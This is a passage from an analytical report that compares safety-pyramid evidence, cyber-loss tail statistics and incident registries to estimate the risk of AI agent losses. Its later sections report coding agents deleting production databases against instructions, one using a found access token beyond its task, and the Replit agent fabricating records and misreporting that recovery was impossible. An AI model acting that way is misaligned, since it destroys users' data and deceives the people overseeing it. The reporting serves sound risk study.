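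Manuele (2011), the best-known critic of the pyramid, argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from minor accidents, and disputes Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts by workers cause 88 percent of accidents. The two issues are related because anyone who blames nearly all accidents on careless workers will expect minor and major accidents to rise and fall together.

### The Texas City explosion

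On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Operators restarting a 170-foot distillation tower had pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Relief valves opened and sent liquid to a vent stack, which overflowed. The liquid formed a vapor cloud, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. Everyone killed was in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report on the explosion in 2007.

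The refinery's injury rate had not reflected this danger. In July 2004 managers reported a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries, and six days before the explosion the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 might be the best ever too. BP's measure counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so it showed how often people were injured but hardly how badly. A senior BP safety manager told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved.

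The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It distinguished personal safety (accidents such as slips and falls) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). BP had greatly improved its personal safety, and the panel found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Other companies also relied on injury rates to judge process safety. The panel's conclusion concerns how BP judged its risks, since the panel was not asked to find the causes of the explosion.

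Other minor events at Texas City were much more closely related to the explosion. The CSB found that:

- Incidents in which material escaped from pipes or vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups.
- The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Only two led to safety investigations, and three were missing from every BP database.

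Counting these events would have given BP a better reason to worry than counting injuries did. But even a complete count would have shown only how often releases occurred, not how likely the next one was to ignite with people nearby.

The records may also have been incomplete. A refinery business plan written shortly before the explosion warned that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences. When staff have reason to hide accidents, a falling count may reflect less reporting rather than fewer accidents.

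### Separate counts for separate hazards

Low injury rates remained a common defense of refinery safety after Texas City. Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* describes a union survey in which 90 percent of 51 refineries reported at least one hazardous condition, such as trailers near high-risk units. An official at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, disputed that there was an industrywide problem, noting that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2008, compared with 5 across manufacturing. Both claims could be true, since a refinery can have few injuries and still have trailers close enough to be hit by an explosion.

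In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that CSB investigators studying the disaster noted a pattern from earlier cases, in which companies tracked injury rates but virtually overlooked process hazards. The investigators recommended tracking whether companies checked safety-critical equipment on time and how crews responded to well-control events.

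The same month, the American Petroleum Institute released a standard for measuring process safety, which the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) credits partly to the Texas City investigation. The top two of its four tiers count larger and smaller releases of material, and the lower two cover challenges to safety systems and failures of routine discipline. The tiers form a pyramid like Heinrich's and keep his idea of learning from minor events, but they count events that could lead to a fire or explosion.

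### A test on 27,000 mines

Texas City is one case, which investigators studied because of the disaster. A broader test needs many workplaces, including those without disasters. Yorio and Moore used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. Roughly one mine-year in 300, or 668 in total, had at least one death.

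The table shows how much one additional event multiplied the odds of a death in the following year. The last column controls for the other types of event and for hours worked.

| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
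| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each type of event predicts deaths when considered alone, as Heinrich would have expected. Much of this is because mines with more working hours have more accidents of every kind. Once the controls are added, the two middle groups no longer have a statistically significant effect, although they make up 99 percent of the injuries. They may still help predict deaths. The two groups tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure, and the data are consistent with each lost-time injury raising the odds of a death by up to 2 percent. At a mine with 30 such injuries a year, that would raise the odds by about 80 percent.

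The best evidence for the pyramid comes from the events without injury. These were nearly seven times as frequent in the year before a death as in other years (1.21 versus 0.18 per 200,000 hours worked), while lost-time injuries were about twice as frequent. Mines must report only certain dangerous events without injury, and about three quarters of those reported were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which Yorio and Moore point out could easily have killed someone. But their model does not control for the type of mine, so part of the association may arise because underground mines have more rock falls and more deaths than gravel pits.

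Yorio and Moore also sorted mines by the total number of working days lost to injuries. With hours controlled for, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no higher odds than mines that lost none. This looks more like a pyramid, but the researchers chose the cut-offs after trying several on the same data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on a new set.

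The study found no fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that it takes about 83 near misses to match the effect of one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the correct figure is about 25 in their first model and about 16 with controls. In the first model, the odds ratio for a near miss is 1.08, which raised to the 25th power is close to 6.63, the odds ratio for a disabling injury. They conclude that reducing minor accidents should reduce deaths by "an unknown proportion". Even that goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the study was observational. Better management could reduce both minor accidents and deaths without the first reduction causing the second.

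Earlier studies also disagreed. Yorio and Moore cite one that found that accidents of different severity had different causes, and another, on British railways, that found they had the same causes. A study of medication errors found no fixed ratio between errors and harm, while several studies in other fields found proportional ratios.

### Deaths and injuries by cause

If the pyramid's assumption were right, each cause would account for about the same share of deaths as of injuries. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) uses the same mine records to list the ten most common causes at each level of severity.

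| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of lost-time injuries | Share of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | Not in top ten |
| Roof falls | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling materials | Not in top ten | 33.7% | Not in top ten |

Combining these shares with the injury counts in the earlier study gives a separate pyramid for each cause. Powered haulage had about one death for every 58 injuries. Handling materials had at most one for every 5,000, because a higher rate would have put it among the top ten causes of death. Across all causes, there was one death for every 193 injuries.

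Suppose the mines had prevented half of all injuries from handling materials. That would have been about 25,000 fewer injuries, or 17 percent of the total. A pyramid with one fixed ratio predicts 17 percent fewer deaths, or about 130, but the change would have saved about five lives at most. Preventing the same number of injuries evenly across all causes could have saved the full 130, so the number of lives saved depends on which accidents a mine prevents.

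Neither mine study tests whether minor accidents predict the very largest disasters. Both record only whether a mine had a death in a given year, not how many people died. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29, counts the same as an accident that killed one. Moore and colleagues did this to keep a single catastrophe from distorting their results. This makes sense for predicting whether a mine will have a fatal year, but it leaves out the differences in severity that determine an extreme total loss.

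### When minor events are informative

Counting minor events helps predict major ones if both have the same causes and develop in the same way. Rock falls that miss everyone and rock falls that kill are the same event until the last moment, so preventing such falls should also prevent deaths. But even a large number of back strains from lifting sacks does little to help a mine predict rock falls.

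The chance that a minor event becomes a major one must also be estimated from data, and one workplace rarely has enough. Suppose a factory records 330 accidents, one of them major, as in Heinrich's pyramid. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio of major accidents to all accidents runs from about 1 in 59 to 1 in 13,000. Estimating the ratio to within about 20 percent takes roughly 100 major accidents. Pooling data from many workplaces can provide that many, but the pooled ratio may be badly wrong for a particular site or hazard. Operators who count AI agent errors to predict major mishaps face the same problem.

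Even a well-measured ratio of minor to major accidents can change while the count of minor accidents stays the same. At Texas City, moving the trailers away would have made each release less deadly, and putting more people beside the stack would have made each one deadlier, but neither change would have affected the number of releases.

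## 2010 to 2026: cyber losses as the closest record to AI agent losses

Companies have used AI agents widely for only a few years, so analysts who need a longer loss record usually turn to cyber losses, such as data breaches, ransomware attacks and software outages. Like agent losses, these come from software, and thousands of companies may run the same program, so one fault can harm them all at once. Cyber insurers also had to set prices before they had much loss history. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a 2025 session at which specialists from a reinsurance broker discussed AI as another influence on their models of cyber catastrophes.

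The main difference between cyber losses and AI agent mishaps is that many costly cyber losses involve an attacker, while a mishap by definition does not. But cyber records also include accidents, such as lost laptops and faulty updates.

### A power law or a lognormal for stolen records

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008; journal version 2010) studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and measured severity by the number of records lost. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean.

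The number of breaches grew rapidly until July 2006 and then leveled off, while the distribution of their sizes hardly changed. When there were more breaches, there were also more huge ones, as Heinrich's pyramid would predict. But the record includes only breaches serious enough to become public. Maillart and Sornette estimated that infected home computers exposed about 50 million Americans to data theft, and the data leave out such small thefts.

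Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, later reached a different conclusion about the curve after testing more than 20 distributions on 2,253 US breaches of all sizes from 2005 to 2015. Only the lognormal passed their test, although breaches above a million records deviated somewhat from it. They found no upward trend in the number or size of breaches.

Edwards and colleagues also separated malicious breaches from negligent ones, which are closer to AI agent mishaps. The median negligent breach exposed 383 records, compared with 3,141 for malicious breaches. But there were nearly twice as many negligent breaches, and 121 of them exposed at least 500,000 records, compared with 93 malicious ones.

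### What the choice of curve changes

The lognormal and power-law curves are almost the same over the range of the data. The lognormal fitted to malicious breaches has a σ of about 3.3. Between 70,000 and 90 million records, its tail falls on average as steeply as a power law with α = 0.74, well within the margin of error of Maillart and Sornette's estimate.

The curves separate at larger sizes. The table shows, for each curve, the predicted number of breaches of more than a million records for every breach above a higher level.

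| Records exposed | Lognormal, σ = 3.3 | Power law, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 | 5 |
| 100 million | 50 | 25 |
| 1 billion | 710 | 126 |
| 10 billion | 16,000 | 630 |

The single-loss approximation works well with either curve. The data contain about 73 malicious breaches a year. At that rate, the lognormal gives an average yearly total of 50 million records and a single-loss estimate of 2.9 billion for the 99.9 percent quantile. The average is less than 2 percent of the quantile, so ordinary breaches add little to it. They mattered much more in the earlier lognormal examples, where σ was 1 or 2.

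The power law gives a much higher quantile. With α = 0.7 and the same number of breaches above 70,000 records, it is about 50 billion records, or roughly six for every person on Earth. With α = 0.8 it is 9 billion, and with α = 0.6 it is 470 billion. Uncertainty about α therefore affects the estimate more than the choice between the two curves does.

The largest possible breach may be much smaller for a single organization than for all organizations together. Maillart and Sornette found that the size of an organization's largest breaches grew in proportion to its number of employees raised to the power 1.3. This suggests that part of the heavy tail comes from pooling small and large organizations, a problem that also affected the bank data. However, Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between a university's enrollment and the size of its breaches.

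Estimating financial losses also requires converting breached records into money. Edwards and colleagues compared a flat cost of $201 per record with a model in which cost grows in proportion to the number of records raised to the power 0.76. A breach of 100 million records costs about $20 billion under the first model and $2.5 billion under the second. The second model also makes the tail lighter, so an α of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.92 for money.

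### The "cyber kittens" study

Data breaches usually harm one organization at a time, but insurers worry most about events that harm many. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) call such events "cyber cats", short for catastrophes, if they cost at least $1 billion, and "cyber kittens" if they cost less. There are too few cats to fit a reliable curve to them alone, so the researchers tested whether cats and kittens could follow the same power law.

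They used a language model to read cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events, covering over 5,000 claims. Four were known catastrophes:

- the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit
- the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims
- the attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers
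- the CrowdStrike outage

Insurance payments are a poor measure of an event's full cost, because a policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit. Henderson and colleagues instead counted the organizations that filed claims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. All four catastrophes ranked among the ten largest events by this measure, which supports its use. But CDK Global came only seventh, so the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost.

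The fitted tail index was 0.74, close to Maillart and Sornette's figure for stolen records. (The paper gives 1.74, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher than the tail index.) An event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times as rare.

To test the fit, the researchers generated artificial data sets from the fitted power law. About 52 percent of these fitted a power law worse than the real data did, so a power law is plausible. The researchers would have rejected it if the figure had been below 10 percent. They also drew 10,000 new samples from the real events, with replacement, and fitted and tested each one, which gave an average of 41 percent.

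This does not rule out lighter tails. On average, a lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted the samples slightly better than a pure power law, but the differences were not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law for their forecasts because they wanted a worst case.

The next table gives their average return periods, the expected number of years between events of at least a given size. The dollar amounts use their assumption that an event the size of MOVEit costs $2 billion.

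| Size compared with MOVEit | Cost | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 times | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The average return periods probably make huge events look too rare. With α = 0.74 and a MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, an event 100 times as large should occur about every 127 years. The average across the samples is 206 years because a few samples with light tails gave extremely long return periods. An insurer estimating the chance of such an event next year should instead average the yearly chances across the samples, which gives more than 1 in 206.

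The last row has the opposite problem. If every row uses the same 10,000 power laws, the other rows imply an average of at least 1,700 years for an event 1,000 times the size of MOVEit.

Henderson and colleagues consider a $200 billion loss manageable for insurers, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion. They also suggest that people's reactions may limit the largest events. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies that had not been hit began switching off their computers as the news spread.

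### Too few catastrophes in the forecast

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compiles public estimates of losses from 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, which can be compared with the forecast. It lists MOVEit at $1 billion in 2025 dollars. Henderson and colleagues' model predicts about one event in 28 years that costs at least ten times as much as MOVEit. They count nine such events in the record, but Johansmeyer's table lists ten.

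The gap narrows if MOVEit cost $2 billion, the figure assumed in the forecast. Five events then qualify, all before 2005. But if the expected number is one, the chance of five or more is still only about 0.4 percent.

One explanation is that the worst events have become rarer. The years from 1998 to 2004 account for 82 percent of the losses in Johansmeyer's record, and two computer worms from that period, SoBig and MyDoom, account for 41 percent. Johansmeyer suggests that cyberspace became safer as it matured. If so, claims from 2020 to 2024 may be a poor guide to AI agents, a much newer technology.

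The early losses may also be exaggerated. Estimates for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before adjusting for inflation, and Johansmeyer admits that many figures come from popular articles with no stated method. The 24 amounts as reported imply a tail index of about 0.5, which means a heavier tail than in the kittens study, but that figure depends largely on a few doubtful estimates.

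### More claims and smaller losses

Insurance claims also let us directly compare the number of claims with the amounts of money involved. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers the insurer's own claims, mainly from medium-sized and large companies. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Claims with a loss | Average loss on those claims | Loss per 100 policies |
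|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | $2.6 million |
| Second half of 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | $907,000 | $2.5 million |
| First half of 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | $1.9 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | $477,000 | $1.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | $0.7 million |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, claims per policy rose by 36 percent while losses per policy fell by 62 percent. The drop in losses will probably turn out smaller, because the full cost of the newest claims is not yet known. Most of the increase in claims came from lawsuits over wrongful data collection, such as website tracking, which usually settle for modest amounts. An insurer that judged its risk by the number of claims would have thought the risk was rising.

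Extortion, mostly through ransomware, made up 5.8 percent of claims in the first half of 2026 but 73 percent of losses. The average extortion claim cost about 44 times as much as the average of all other claims. Extortion's share of losses was also between 65 and 75 percent in 2024 and 2025.

Losses that began at a vendor were much less stable. They made up 81.5 percent of all losses in the first half of 2024 but 2.3 percent two years later. Their share of claims fell much less, from 61.3 to 31.8 percent. The earlier period included the attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK Global, which interrupted business at many clients at once and led to single claims of more than $10 million. Resilience attributes the drop to the fact that no similar event occurred in the later period, and warns that its clients are still exposed to one.

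### One faulty update: one loss or thousands?

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Affected companies lost $44 million on average, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. These figures imply about 123 affected companies, so the outage can count as 123 losses averaging $44 million or as one loss of $5.4 billion.

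CyberCube's *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage* estimates that a similar event happens once every two to six years. Suppose an identical outage occurs every four years on average.

| | Each company's loss counted separately | Whole outage counted as one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Losses a year, λ | 31 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | $44 million | $5.4 billion |
| Average yearly total | $1.35 billion | $1.35 billion |
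| Estimated chance of a year above $5 billion | 0 | 25% |

The averages agree, but the single-loss approximation gives very different chances of an extreme year. The first method gives zero because no company lost close to $5 billion. Adding the ordinary losses back still leaves the chance practically zero if losses are independent, because a year above $5 billion would need at least 114 of them and only 31 are expected.

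The second method is right for the combined loss, because the companies' losses had the same cause and happened at the same time. Its estimate of 25 percent is close to the exact 22 percent chance of at least one outage in a year. A single airline can use either method, because the outage causes it one loss under both.

Grouping losses by event also changes the shape of the severity distribution. As with hurricane claims, the heavy tail comes from the number of victims, not from the size of each victim's loss. In the kittens study, grouping turned more than 1,000 claims a year into about 30 events a year, and the number of victims per event had a tail index of 0.74. But grouping leaves insurers and operators of AI agents with far fewer losses from which to estimate the tail.

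The definition of an event also determines who pays. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to cover an insurer's losses above $50 million from any single event, and an outage leads to 100 claims of $5 million each. The reinsurer pays $450 million if the outage counts as one event, and nothing if each claim counts as a separate event. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* recommends this kind of cover and calls for a clear definition of a systemic event. The supplier whose product failed may bear only a small part of the cost. According to IRMI's *Coverage for the CrowdStrike Incident under Cyber Insurance*, Delta Air Lines demanded $500 million from CrowdStrike, which replied that its liability was capped at less than $10 million.

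Insurance records contain only part of the loss from such an event. Guy Carpenter (2024) estimated the insured loss at just $300 million to $1 billion, partly because policies usually cover business interruption only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes, and many companies recovered before their cover began, so their losses never became claims.

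The outage also shows that a company with few everyday losses can still be exposed to a catastrophe. CyberCube points out that the companies directly affected were generally following good practice by installing security updates automatically. Automatic updates protect companies from ordinary attacks but also let a faulty update reach them all at once. CyberCube therefore suggests that insurers may need to charge more for catastrophe risk when a company has lower routine losses.

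AI agents could create the same trade-off if an operator moves its whole fleet to a new model that makes fewer routine errors but has a rare, serious fault. The specialists at the 2025 session that Actuarial Review describes said that two leading cyber modeling firms did not yet consider AI widespread or important enough to cause a CrowdStrike-style failure. A year later, Resilience warned that one automated change by AI agents could spread across every production system at once and cause wider damage than the CrowdStrike outage.

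## 2025 and 2026: the record of AI agent mishaps

Researchers have begun to collect hundreds of AI agent incidents, but very few of the records give the loss in money. The collections sort incidents by cause, severity, or whether the lost data was recovered. They show what agents have destroyed and how often people got it back. None of them fits a distribution to the financial losses, so they provide no tail index like the one Maillart and Sornette found for stolen records.

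### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live production database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a task that a person had given it.

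The deleted database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent also made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. By Lemkin's account, the agent reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones so that an agent working on a program would not have access to live data.

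PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

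The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed storage to be deleted. The volume contained the production data, and Railway kept its backups in the same place, so one command deleted both.

PocketOS's newest backup elsewhere was about three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the businesses rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

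Both agents made a fairly simple error by deleting data that nobody had asked them to delete. PocketOS would have lost only a few minutes if its agent had run the same command on an empty test volume, and three months of customer data if Railway had not recovered it. The size of the loss therefore depended mostly on what the agent could access and whether a usable copy survived. Accounts of both incidents describe lost data and hours of work but give no total in money, so neither incident can be plotted on a severity curve.

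### How many recorded incidents are mishaps?

Kumar and colleagues compiled a registry of 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, from which they merged 115 duplicates. They required a source and a supporting quotation for every record.

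Kumar and colleagues count harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence, as in the Replit deletion. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as demonstrated harm because nobody documented any damage to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
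| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve realized harm. That percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on how many vulnerabilities researchers choose to publish. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Dropping that site raises the share of these records with realized harm from 24 to 31 percent, and dropping the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent. Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a failure rate. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

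The 92 failures without an attacker come closest to mishaps, but they include physical systems such as self-driving vehicles. Only 38 of them involved generative AI systems that took actions themselves, and 34 of those caused realized harm. The registry has fields for financial loss and reversibility, but too few sources give this information for the researchers to analyze it. Even if the financial loss were known for all 34 failures, an analyst who fitted a tail to the largest 5 percent would have about two losses to work with.

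### What people lost and what they recovered

Reports about coding agents contain more detail on the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm to somebody, 49 demonstrated a way to cause harm, and 83 described a weakness without showing any impact. The paper analyzed the consequences of the 207 reports in the first two groups.

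Of the cases where reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40 percent were unrecoverable (23 percent with total data loss and 17 percent with partial loss). Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to reverse. These percentages don't measure what the data was worth, so permanently losing a holiday photo counts the same as permanently losing a customer database.

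The size of a mistake may have little to do with the size of the damage. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that character also stands for the user's home directory, and because the agent had not marked it as a literal file name, the command deleted the whole directory. In another case, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. An error log might record either event as one badly formed command among many that did nothing.

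In 42 percent of cases, the damage went beyond the agent's project and reached system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An operator that relies on agents to report their own errors could therefore miss serious ones.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also graded failures by severity. The study began with 16,586 issues from 13 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed that 547 were safety failures during ordinary use. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reviewers rated 176 of the failures high and 150 critical, which together make up 60 percent.

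The percentage depends heavily on the total used. The same 326 serious failures are 2 percent of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, and an unknown but surely much smaller share of everything the agents did. The researchers had already removed ordinary bugs with no operational impact, and they note that people mostly report failures that are severe and easy to see.

Of the 547 failures, 170 caused data loss and 48 caused financial loss. One developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 instead of about $30.

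Al Hasan and Biswas use that bill as an example of a critical failure, the highest grade. A loss of $2.4 million would get the same grade, so the grades can't be used to estimate how quickly losses become rarer above a few thousand dollars. The bill is also far smaller than the bank and cyber losses that analysts have used to estimate tails. Lawsuits over AI involve far larger sums, but most concern chatbots and search results rather than actions by agents.

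### Selective reporting can change the tail

A bias towards reporting severe cases inflates their share of the record and can make the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose that agents cause 10,000 losses above $1,000, which follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. Suppose also that the chance of a public report is 1 percent for losses in the lowest of three size bands, 10 percent in the middle band and 100 percent in the highest.

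| Size of loss | Actual losses | Chance of a public report | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 9,684 | 1% | 97 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 306 | 10% | 31 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The actual number of losses falls about 32-fold from one band to the next, but the reported number falls only about threefold. An analyst who saw only the reports would estimate α at about 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

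The bias disappears above the size at which every loss becomes public. Nobody knows what that size is for agents, or whether it exists. Trout and colleagues point out that businesses also have a reason to hide embarrassing failures. If they are best at hiding the largest losses, the public record will make the tail look too light instead.

### Fewer incidents per use

Trout and colleagues built indexes of AI incidents and AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and usage by about 350 percent. Over the two years, the incident index nearly quadrupled, while incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. That falling rate would be reassuring if the severity distribution stayed the same.

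The incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports
- OpenAI's reports and removals of harmful content
- Anthropic's account bans and reports of child exploitation material
- lawsuits over generative AI

Much of this record involves people misusing chatbots rather than agents making mistakes. The usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending on AI models, which has double weight.

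The fall is between 69 and 89 percent whichever series is left out. But the only comparison Trout and colleagues found of incidents and usage at the same company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's content moderation actions per message fell by 12.5 percent between 2024 and 2025. Better detection may partly explain why the improvement was smaller, since a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

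Trout and colleagues report an overall decline but don't claim to have measured its rate, because they have only three yearly data points, some series have no data for 2023, and the index combines actual harm with prevented harm and unproven allegations. They also say the decline doesn't show how losses are distributed.

This last caveat matters most for extreme losses. If incidents per use fall by 80 percent but the share of incidents that are serious rises fivefold, the chance of a serious loss per use stays the same.

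### Are the largest losses growing?

Trout and colleagues believe that the most severe AI mishaps are becoming more severe, and they cite a series of examples. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A 2025 example is a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, which alleged that false claims by Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

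These cases show that AI systems now operate where the stakes are higher, but the cases are weak evidence about the tail of agent losses. They involve chatbots and search, and the largest sums are claims or guesses about settlements. Trout and colleagues also chose which cases to include, so these may not be the largest losses of their years.

The record loss would grow somewhat even if severity had not changed, because more incidents give more chances for a huge one. With a Pareto tail and α = 1.5, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss about 2.4 times as large. The jump from C$800 to tens of millions is far greater, but the first figure is an airline refund and the second is a company's lost contracts, so the jump reflects the spread of AI use more than any single severity distribution.

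Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers or insurance brokers. They have a commercial interest in both halves of the argument, since insurance is easier to sell when a technology looks manageable but its worst losses look frightening. Readers can judge the index for themselves because its data and weaknesses are disclosed, but the claim about rising severity rests much more on the authors' judgment.

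### Severity grades for self-driving vehicles

Self-driving vehicles have a longer record than software agents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025. They gave each severity grade a weight and compared the weighted series with a simple count of incidents. The last column is calculated from their weights.

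| Grade | Weight | Incidents | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Negligible and minor incidents make up 96 percent of the total. The number of incidents per month shows no clear trend (p = 0.775). The severity-weighted series rises slightly, but not significantly at the 5 percent level (p = 0.078). The correlation between the two series is 0.47, so the months with the most incidents were often not the ones with the most severe incidents.

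The grades are a poor measure of harm because they come from a field that rates impact on national security. None of the known fatal crashes is graded severe. The three incidents graded substantial include one involving a navigation app during a wildfire and another about allegedly misleading claims for Tesla's driving software, but not the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018. If those two crashes had been graded severe, together they would have made up about 36 percent of the total weight.

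Even accurate grades would hide a heavy tail here, because the highest weight is only 50 times the lowest, while money losses can differ by a factor of a million. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) has a similar problem. It measures how concentrated severity was across 1,498 AI incidents of all kinds, and finds the greatest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. The method can help rank categories of harm, but it uses ordered grades, which cannot give a tail index for money losses.

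California requires companies testing self-driving vehicles to report every collision, so these reports can also be used to check incident databases. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between monthly incidents in the database and reported collisions. In October 2023 the operator Cruise suspended its vehicles after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the database averaged more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, so an analyst relying on it could have concluded that the suspension made matters worse. The researchers attribute the increase to a spike in media coverage.

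### Why agent losses may have a heavy tail

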